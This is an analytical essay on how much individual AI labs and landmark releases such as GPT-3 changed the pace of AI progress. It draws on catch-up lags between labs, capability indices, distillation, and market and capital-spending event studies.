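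Independence may become still harder to establish when researchers use the same AI models. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (July 2026), Peter Hall described a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in the University of California system who had used the same OpenAI model on the same problem. They were more like two groups consulting the same expert than two separate inventors. In September, a dispute followed OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's software with unpublished drafts. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the mathematicians' private data. It at first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from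 their use had helped improve its models, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Discoveries that might have waited decades

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection before either had published it. But the historian Peter Bowler argues in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) that without Darwin, the theory would have had little influence until the early twentieth century. Biologists would still have accepted evolution, but mostly through other explanations of how it worked. Wallace had the idea but lacked Darwin's reputation and decades of evidence. In physics, the usual example of one person's effect on timing is general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Many historians think it could have taken decades longer without him.

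Few people were seriously attempting what Einstein attempted. In the random-arrival formula, the delay from removing one team grows without limit as the number of teams falls to one. The closest parallel in AI is probably the early bet on large general-purpose models.

Even a lab that is replaceable at every step can save a lot of time overall. Merton found that at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries were also made independently by others, about thirty people in all. Someone else could have replaced Kelvin on each discovery, but it took the whole group to cover them all. Now suppose that advanced AI requires ten discoveries in a row, and that four equal teams pursue each one at the rates in the earlier example. Together they need ten years on average. With one team missing from the start, each discovery takes four months longer on average, and the whole sequence takes thirteen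 years and four months. The delay would be shorter if the missing team's researchers went to work for the other three.

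## How early was GPT-3, and how much did it speed up its rivals?

The history of invention suggests how long a second inventor usually takes to appear, but it can't give a figure for one AI model. The most detailed attempt to estimate one is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which does so for GPT-3. Ben Cottier, the think tank's researcher on the project, spent about 500 hours on it, mostly in 2022, and consulted about thirty people, roughly seventeen of whom had worked on large language models.

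Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, and that knowing about it sped up language-model work at Google and DeepMind by six months. (DeepMind was then a separate lab under the same parent company.) Cottier warned that many of the study's conclusions rest on argument and intuition more than on hard evidence, but gave enough detail for anyone to redo the calculations.

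### When was a model of GPT-3's size due?

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models and the training compute that each one used. On a chart where each step up the vertical axis means ten times more compute, the models lie roughly along a rising straight line. Cottier took the line as it stood just before GPT-3's release in May 2020, extended it, and read off when it reached GPT-3's compute, about 3 × 10^23 operations. The calculation amounts to

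months early = 12 × log₁₀(C / T) / g

where C is the model's compute, T is the amount that the trend implied for its release date, and g is the trend's growth in powers of ten per year. For language models g was 0.8, or a little over sixfold growth a year, and the line reached GPT-3's level in October 2021. GPT-3 was therefore 17 months early, having used roughly fourteen times as much compute as the trend implied.

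The result depends on which models go into the trend. Cottier tried five versions and gave each a weight.

| Models in the trend | Months GPT-3 was early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models since about 2016 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Language models since about 2010 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Unusually large models of all kinds | 22 | 0.1 |
| All models since about 2010 | 33 | 0.2 |
| All models since about 2016 | 75 | 0.1 |

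The weighted average is about 25 months, but the highest figure is more than eight times the lowest. The highest, 75 months, comes from a trend line that rises only 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a model of GPT-3's size would not have been trained until the second half of 2026, yet by March 2023 GPT-4 had already used nearly seventy times as much compute as GPT-3. Cottier thought the data behind this line were very noisy and gave the figure little weight, but it still contributes 7.5 of the 25 months.

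### From 25 months to 11

A line through the middle of the data shows when an average notable model would reach GPT-3's compute, but Cottier wanted to know when the largest one would. Some models were far above the line. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, had used about eleven times as much compute as the trend implied. Cottier therefore made a second estimate, using the date when the 17-month line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was late July 2020, which makes GPT-3 only two months early.

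The third estimate came from an unnamed researcher who had trained language models at an AI safety lab. This person thought GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier took this to mean that GPT-3 was 12 months early, and weighted the three estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The estimate with the tenfold allowance gets half the weight, and Cottier chose that allowance by looking at the chart. A threefold allowance would have made GPT-3 about ten months early on that estimate and nearly 15 months early overall. Dropping the 75-month line would reduce the overall estimate to about nine months.

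The published 90% interval, from 5 to 17 months, is probably too narrow. Cottier left out the 75-month result, found that the other four had a standard deviation of 10 months, and used 10 months either way as the 90% margin for each of the three estimates. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel when averaged, and the margin shrinks to about six months. But one standard deviation either way covers only about 68% of a normal distribution, and covering 90% takes about 16 months. The errors also aren't independent, because two of the estimates use the same trend line, and Cottier acknowledged that the interval should be wider for this reason. With the larger margin, the range is about 1 to 21 months if the errors are independent. If all three errors go in the same direction, it runs from about five months late to 27 months early.

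Even with more data, estimates of how early a model was still depend on the trend chosen. After tripling the number of compute estimates in its database, Epoch AI found that between 2010 and June 2020, compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for those among the ten largest when released. A model with ten times the compute its trend implied would be two years early at the slower rate and 14 months early at the faster one.

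### Did the other labs hurry?

The figure of 11 months doesn't measure how much GPT-3 sped up its rivals. If Google had already been building something similar, GPT-3 could have arrived a year ahead of the trend and changed nothing at Google. And a model that arrived exactly on trend could still persuade a sceptical rival to start a project years earlier than it otherwise would have.

But Cottier used it as a starting point and adjusted it based on the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on the paper about Gopher, DeepMind's first model of this size, said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. The unnamed researcher's estimate of a year also supports a large effect. It fits this question better than the question about the trend, where Cottier had already counted it.

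Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, did not find GPT-3 surprising, but called it "impressive from an engineering point of view". Turc thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale but couldn't guess when, and wasn't sure that Google would have made it a priority. Cottier also noted that the leading labs had become more interested in such models since 2018. For these reasons he lowered the estimate to six months. He also widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months, because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

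Turc's lack of surprise may not have been typical. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers and reported that the rise of large language models took many people in the field entirely by surprise. But that rise spanned several years of progress, and people remember their surprise imperfectly.

It is harder to argue that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind by much. Irving said that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, well before GPT-3 became public. Gopher finished training in December 2020, although DeepMind didn't publish it for another year. Since the work was already under way and training finished only seven months after GPT-3's release, GPT-3 may have sped it up by a few months, but probably not by a year. The delay in publishing Gopher also weakens one of Cottier's arguments for thinking that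 rivals probably started late, which is that nobody announced a comparable model until the Korean company Naver did in 2021.

Google may have gained more. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers for such a model, and lacked only the insight that scaling up would be so useful and predictable. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's language-model work, gave a somewhat different explanation in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. In his account, Google's Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had wanted since 2017 to build a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), nearly six times as many as GPT-3 would have. But researchers at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job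 had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

If Luan is right, at least one person at Google had the insight, but the lab had no way to give it enough chips. Google might then have taken much longer than six months without GPT-3, because one researcher's good idea would not have been enough to change the company's internal market. A rival's success gives managers a reason to step in, which would fit Irving's remark about an organisational push at DeepMind. Luan had a stake in this account, since by 2024 he was running a start-up and crediting OpenAI's win to focus and big bets. But he was also one of the few people who had seen both companies from the inside.

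Luan recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he expected Google to get there first. A well-placed insider at the time would therefore have thought that another lab would soon build a similar model if OpenAI didn't. Google's later difficulties suggest that this would have been a mistake.

Epoch AI finds that growth in the compute used to train the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, though the date of the change is uncertain by a year or more. Language models had started small and had by then caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. If GPT-3 had set off a lasting rush, growth should have sped up. This looks more like a level shift than a rate shift, but growth might have slowed even more without GPT-3.

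The six months also leave out OpenAI's own progress. Cottier estimated the effect of rivals knowing about GPT-3, which implicitly compares what happened with a world in which OpenAI trained the model and kept it secret. If OpenAI had never trained it, OpenAI's later models would presumably have been delayed too, so the total effect would be larger. On the other hand, speeding up rivals by six months may have brought a later milestone forward by much less than six months.

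### Which part of the release had the effect?

OpenAI tried not to draw attention to GPT-3 at first. An employee told Shevlane, for the doctoral thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, that releasing "a really big, dull paper" had seemed the responsible thing to do. The paper gave little prominence to examples of the model's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post about it. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, observed that it met with "remarkably little interest from researchers".

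That changed when outsiders could try the model. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving early customers access through an API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive its replies. In mid-July some of them posted demonstrations online, and the most popular showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate of tweets rose from almost nothing to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked the same week, nearly two months after the paper came out.

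Cottier ranked publicity first among the things that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. But this ranking covers developers of every size, and Cottier was very unsure whether the publicity changed any decision at the leading labs. Google's researchers could understand the GPT-3 paper without demonstrations, so if the demonstrations mattered at Google, it was probably because they impressed people who controlled budgets and would never have read the paper.

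Connor Leahy, who had tried to reproduce GPT-2 as a student and later studied such models full-time, told Shevlane that researchers had widely considered scaling silly, and that OpenAI "just torched all of that". In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google engineers Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and credited GPT-3 with first showing that large language models can pick up a task from a few examples. This shows that Google's engineers had noticed GPT-3, but not when they would have reached the same conclusion without it.

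Cottier could not tell how much of the six months came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge that reached other labs informally, so it is hard to say which decision caused the speedup. If it came mostly from the publicity around demonstrations, OpenAI could have published its paper, kept the API private and had much less effect on its rivals. If the paper was enough for the people who mattered, selling access added little. If researchers at other labs had already heard about the model from friends at OpenAI, neither publishing nor selling access made much difference, and the speedup came mainly from training the model.

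### Published code, settings and donated chips

After learning that GPT-3 worked, smaller developers could also draw on what other groups published. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which these groups publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods until outsiders can build something close to a model that its developer never released.

The chipmaker Nvidia contributed one of the most useful tools, Megatron, a program that splits the training of a large model across many chips. Nvidia released the code but not the trained model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that companies like Nvidia have an incentive to make it easy to train large models on the machines they sell. One of the Brown students who had reproduced GPT-2 said that a high school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built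 using the code. It was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3.

Cottier estimated what some of these materials were worth to Meta and to EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3 and ended up with a model about a ninth of its size:

| What was published or missing | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, published by OpenAI | Saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
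| Free training code, missing | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Free training code, missing | Delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, missing | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

EleutherAI's biggest obstacle was getting enough chips. The cloud company CoreWeave lent it some for free, partly to test its own new hardware, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. Meta could afford to train one, OPT-175B, and training had become cheaper by then. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3's, partly because newer chips were up to six times more efficient.

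Cottier doubts that the published code, settings and data had much effect on Google or DeepMind, which could produce their own. These resources let more organisations build models like GPT-3, but those organisations were behind the leading labs, so saving them a month or two probably did little to bring the next advance forward.

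## What does the time rivals take to catch up reveal?

The catch-up lag is the time between the first model at some level of capability and a rival's model at that level. Cottier had to guess what Google and DeepMind would have done without GPT-3, but anyone can look up when rivals announced models as good as the leader's. The lag seems to measure directly how much the leader mattered. If a rival matches a model within four months, then without the leader the world would apparently have waited only four months longer.

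That is correct only if the rival would have done the same work at the same speed without the leader. Rivals usually know what the leader has done and react to it.

### When the lag is the right number

When a rival reaches the same result independently, the time it takes to catch up equals the time the first effort gained. The clearest cases are secret results. Clifford Cocks's encryption method, for example, could neither help the MIT team that rediscovered it four years later nor push them to work faster.

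The lag underestimates how far the leader brought a capability forward if the leader's release spurred the rival or taught it something. Suppose a rival matches a model after 12 months, and the release sped it up by 6. Without the leader, the rival would have needed 18 months, so the leader brought the capability forward by 18 months rather than 12. A very influential release can therefore have a short lag, because it helped rivals catch up sooner.

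The lag is longer than the time the leader saved if the rival held back a finished model or switched to other work. A lab that has been beaten may spend a few extra months making its result more novel, or drop the project because the leader already has the customers. Without the leader, it would have announced its model sooner.

These corrections can be combined:

time gained = observed lag + time the leader saved the rival − time the rival held back or spent on other goals

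If the rival in the example had finished its model three months before announcing it, and the milestone is the date at which some lab first had the capability, the answer is 12 + 6 − 3 = 15 months. If the milestone is instead public access, and the rival would have held its model back for three months anyway, the answer stays at 18 months, because the public would have had to wait those three months too.

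When there are several rivals, the one that matters is the one that would have arrived first without the leader. It may not be the rival that actually caught up first, because a quick imitator can beat a slower lab that didn't need the leader's example.

### GPT-3 and Gopher

The lag also depends on which dates one compares. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about seven months before its paper of May 2020. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published its paper a year later. These four dates give four different lags:

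| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's paper | Gopher's paper | 19 months |
| End of GPT-3's training | End of Gopher's training | 14 months |
| GPT-3's paper | End of Gopher's training | 7 months |
| End of GPT-3's training | Gopher's paper | 26 months |

A second lab had the capability 14 months after the first. That is the gap between the papers, plus the seven months OpenAI waited to publish, minus the twelve months DeepMind waited.

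At the time, outsiders could see only the papers. By the summer of 2021, DeepMind had had a stronger model than GPT-3 for more than six months, but it appeared to have failed to match GPT-3 for over a year. Even now, the date for GPT-3 is partly guesswork. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper by "months", but Cottier inferred the rest from other clues and has little confidence in the exact figure.

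The catch-up time depends on which rival is chosen. Naver's model came 12 months after GPT-3's paper, and Meta's OPT-175B came two years after it. The two-year gap is a misleading measure of difficulty because most developers with enough chips wanted to beat GPT-3 or adapt it to another language, and had little reason to replicate it.

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by six months. Adding that to the 14-month lag gives 20 months. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind only two or three months, the total is 16 or 17.

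The same arithmetic shows a problem in Cottier's study. Cottier also estimated that the world would have waited six months for another such model if OpenAI had published nothing. But Gopher finished training seven months after the GPT-3 paper, even though DeepMind had GPT-3 as an example. If the example saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have taken about 13 months. The two estimates are consistent only if some other lab was closer to such a model than DeepMind and never announced it. Cottier's 90% interval, from 1 to 18 months, does include 13.

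### How far apart are the labs now?

Measuring a lag today requires a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical model uses those results to estimate how difficult each test is and how capable each AI model is, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

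On this index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag had been about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It is longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where the best open model in October 2026 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

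Even the four-month figure depends on the method. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months. Because scores rise in jumps, dividing the gap by the average yearly rise can give a different answer from counting back to the first closed model with a given score.

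The leading American labs are closer together. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI and Anthropic both passed 155 on 5 February 2026, Google passed it two weeks later and Meta on 8 April. The choice of threshold can greatly change such comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 149.89. If matching GPT-5 means scoring at least 150, Opus 4.5 fell a tenth of a point short, and Anthropic took six months to catch up, with its next large model. That shortfall is far smaller than the uncertainty interval for each score, which is around ten points wide.

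The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have stayed small. In mid-July, their models, released a month apart, held the top two places on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Their near-tied proofs in November also suggest a small gap.

Chinese labs are further behind, though estimates vary widely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this later Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2's release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*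 (scaling01, 2026) measured Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI indices, using scaling01's own preliminary score for the Epoch AI index.

| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all skills | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
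| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. More than half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can practise for. CAISI also uses a private test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks on that test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 78%. On a public set of school mathematics problems, the same two models scored 99% and 100%, because the test is too easy to show which good model is ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more useful than open ones with similar scores, so lags estimated from benchmarks may be too short.

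Sources also disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and US labs is narrowing. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese labs as catching up by using their chips more efficiently. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on copying.

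All the lags in the table are measured backward, from a new Chinese model to an older American one. Scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's best model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the forecast was 6.6 to 12.5 months, about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index. The forward-looking gap is closer to the counterfactual question because it concerns the capability the leader has just added, but it can only be forecast until the follower catches up.

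### Copying a leader's answers

A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the White House and all the leading American labs have accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as one way Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips. How much it helps is unknown, and the analysts in Osmonbekov's article don't think it is the only reason for the Chinese developers' progress.

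Distillation makes the lag weaker evidence of how much the leader sped things up, because a rival can copy a capability only after someone else has built it. For example, a lab might need three years to reach some capability by itself but only four months to copy it from a leader. The observed lag would be four months, but if nobody else had the capability, removing the leader would delay it by the full three years.

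But removing one of three equally good leaders would barely slow the copier, since it could copy either of the others. Distillation is therefore weak evidence against the claim that any one American lab is replaceable, and much stronger evidence against the claim that Chinese labs could replace all of them.

A rival that lags further behind on some skills than on others may have copied its competitors. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest tests of breaking into software, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies block many requests for that kind of help, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few examples to learn from. Scaling01 noticed that since autumn 2025, Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing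 power. Distillation might explain that too, but so might practice on well-known tests or the relative ease of following a known route.

If Chinese labs fall further behind after the crackdown, that would be some evidence that copying had kept the gap small. Tighter chip controls over the same period would make the evidence hard to interpret.

### Models that nobody outside can see

Labs still finish models well before they release them. Scaling01 points out that Anthropic's employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that US officials delayed the release of the latest American models by several more weeks because they worried about hackers. In July, Scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back stronger models they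 had already finished.

If American labs wait three months before a release and Chinese labs don't wait at all, a lag that looks like four months is really seven. Between American labs, release dates could make the gap look either too small or too large. Two companies that release equally good models in the same week may have finished them months apart, and a company that seems to have fallen behind may have a better model it hasn't released, as DeepMind did in 2021.

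Secrecy also reduces how much a leader can speed up its rivals. Competitors can't copy the answers of a model they can't access, though rumours may still convince them that something is possible. As labs keep more of their best work internal, observed lags should become less reliable, but a larger share of the true lag should reflect rivals' independent work.

### One lab and the whole field

The short lags between American labs today are good evidence that no single lab has much effect on when a given capability arrives. Anthropic released an equivalent to OpenAI's February model the same day, and Google released one two weeks later. Because labs may have unreleased models and rivals may have benefited from OpenAI's earlier work, the delay without OpenAI might have been several months rather than weeks, but a delay of years seems unlikely.

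This applies only to removing a lab now, after its rivals have had years to learn from it.

Short lags are also poor evidence of how fast the whole group would otherwise be moving. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. If a lag always equalled the time gained, a world with no American AI labs in those years would be only 7 months behind ours. That is very hard to believe, because Chinese developers could learn so much from American papers, products and model outputs.

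Labs that push each other to spend more can stay a month apart whether they all progress quickly or slowly. Suppose that without one of them, the others would face less competition and progress 10% more slowly. A milestone four years away would then take 53 months instead of 48, a delay of more than five months rather than the one month the lag suggests. Such a slowdown can't be detected from release dates, because it would affect every lab at once.

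## Did markets, investment and compute change course after landmark releases?

The lags between labs can't show whether a release made all of them move faster, but share and bond prices, spending on data centres, chip sales, or the speed at which models improve might. Prices react quickly, so researchers can study the days around a release. Spending and capability change more slowly and need a different method.

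### How an event study works

An event study compares what happened around a dated event with what a model fitted to earlier data would have predicted. To study a share price, a researcher first picks an estimation window, usually several months that end before news of the event could have leaked, and measures how the share normally moves with the market. This gives an expected return for each day around the event. The abnormal return is whatever is left over:

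abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here, a is the share's usual daily drift and b is how strongly the share responds to the market. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the days around the event and tests whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share has no drift and moves 1.5% for every 1% the market moves. On the day of a release the market rises 1% and the share rises 4%, so the abnormal return is 2.5%. Over five days the abnormal returns add up to 6%. If abnormal returns normally vary by about 2% a day, their five-day total varies by 2% × √5, or about 4.5%, and chance alone would produce a move of at least 6% in either direction nearly one time in five. Averaging over thirty similar releases reduces this variation to about 0.8%, so even an average gain of 2% would be hard to attribute to chance.

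Researchers therefore study many releases together. But ChatGPT is a single case, and an average over thirty releases can't separate its effect from that of a minor update.

### Bond yields around thirty releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied a version of this method to US government bonds. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's payments are fixed, so AI can't raise them as it might raise a company's profits. If its price changes, investors have probably changed how they value money in the distant future.

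Yields on long-term Treasury bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected, fell around the releases. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price and holding it until it pays out, so yields fall when prices rise. For some Treasury bonds the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, enough to raise the price of a bond that pays out in twenty years by about 2%. Yields began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release and stayed lower for about six weeks after it.

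Sixteen of the thirty dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. To account for this, Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases near that day. They then ran two tests to estimate how often thirty dates unrelated to AI would give a similar result. In the first, they drew thirty random trading days 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated the analysis each time. In the second, they kept the release dates and shifted the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it could use only the releases up to early July 2025.

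They also divided the releases by how volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus changed their predictions of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The p-values in the table, corrected for the number of bonds tested, are the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields.

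| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

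The fall is therefore fairly well established for the three weeks on either side of a release, and less so for six. It is concentrated around the releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI, which suggests that investors were reacting to the same news. The result holds when any single date is dropped, including GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But dropping some combinations of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant.

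Yields don't rise after disappointing releases, as they should if investors respond to news about progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. Forecasters' average confidence that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters later became almost certain.

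It is harder to explain why yields fell. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so good news about AI should push yields up. In a standard model, the falls would mean that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over thirty releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 3 points, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. They also consider other explanations, such as AI enriching people who save much of their wealth and so buy more bonds. Because the cause is so uncertain, nobody can convert a change in yields into months of AI progress.

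*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) casts more doubt on the idea that investors were responding to the pace of progress. Björkegren studied 47 releases, about half of them of open-weight models. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The effect across all releases was close to zero. He found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. The technology in open and closed models is similar, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about when it will arrive.

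### Shares in companies exposed to AI

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. They ranked American companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in that use over the previous 13 weeks, then compared the top fifth of companies with the bottom fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

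From the release day to five trading days later, the top fifth gained 1.7% more than the bottom fifth. Adjusting for common influences on share returns, such as company size and recent momentum, reduced the difference to 0.9% and weakened the statistical support. From five days before a release to ten days after, the gap reached about 3.5%, compared with only about 2% for 36 releases by other developers.

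The top fifth also did better in ordinary weeks. It beat the bottom fifth by an average of 0.6% a week over the whole period, which would come to about 1.9% over a sixteen-day window. That roughly equals the gap around the lesser releases and is about half the gap around the major ones. When Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases, the average gap was still 0.34% a week.

The share data run from March 2024 to March 2026, so they don't cover the releases of ChatGPT or GPT-4. The "exposed" companies also aren't mainly the ones that build AI. Retailers were the most exposed industry on average, and the chipmaker AMD had one of the most negative exposures. A rise in the top fifth therefore doesn't mean that investors were sending more money to AI labs. Nvidia's share price would be a more direct sign of expected spending on AI, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its movements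 near releases were mostly similar to those near random dates.

### News about progress and causes of progress

Prices can move sharply after a model release even if the release has no effect on anything that happens later. The lab finished the model weeks or months earlier, and investors learn from the release how far AI has already come. Similarly, a drug maker's shares jump when its drug passes the final trial, although the announcement doesn't improve the drug.

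Suppose a release convinces investors that advanced AI will arrive a year sooner than they thought. They may have learned that AI was already a year further along, or they may expect the release to start a race that brings advanced AI forward by a year. Market prices could move by the same amount in either case, but only the race would count as acceleration. The Metaculus forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. If the median moves six months earlier after a release, forecasters may just be correcting an old mistake.

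A release can also speed up AI without moving prices much that week. Some outsiders see models early (the evaluation group METR had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did), so part of the reaction may come before the window opens. Investors may also not realise at first how important a release is. Fifteen trading days after ChatGPT's launch, in December 2022, most of the spending that people now attribute to it was still months or years away.

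### Spending on data centres

Spending could be better evidence, because money pays for later progress. The usual method for data that arrive every quarter or year is an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and lets both its height and its steepness change afterwards:

log(spending) = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The logarithm turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. The old trend is a + b × t, and extending it past T gives the counterfactual. A nonzero c is a level shift, and a nonzero d is a rate shift.

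Capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has roughly quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI estimates that it is growing 72% a year, with a 90% interval from 66% to 78%. Spending was still on that trend in the first quarter of 2026, at $156.1 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this was about $1 billion more than the group had projected. But Epoch AI chose to start its trend line in the second quarter of 2023 and did not test whether growth changed then or at another time.

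Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the largest cloud companies back to 2020, which allow a rough test of whether spending changed course. Spending grew by about 28% a year between 2020 and 2022, and the last column of the table extrapolates from that growth rate.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | At 28% growth from 2022 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
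| 2022 | 159 | 159 |
| 2023 | 154 | 204 |
| 2024 | 241 | 261 |
| 2025 | 416 | 334 |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | 777 | 427 |

Spending fell in the year after ChatGPT's launch and didn't rise above the old trend until 2025. An interrupted time series with the break at the launch would show, if taken literally, that ChatGPT first cut spending by about a quarter and then made it grow much faster. Few people would believe that ChatGPT caused the initial fall. Counterpoint Research's *Global Data Center Capex Spends* (2023) attributed the weak spending to expensive borrowing, cuts by business customers and slow growth in cloud revenue. In July 2023, the firm still expected cloud companies' spending to grow by only 7.8% that year.

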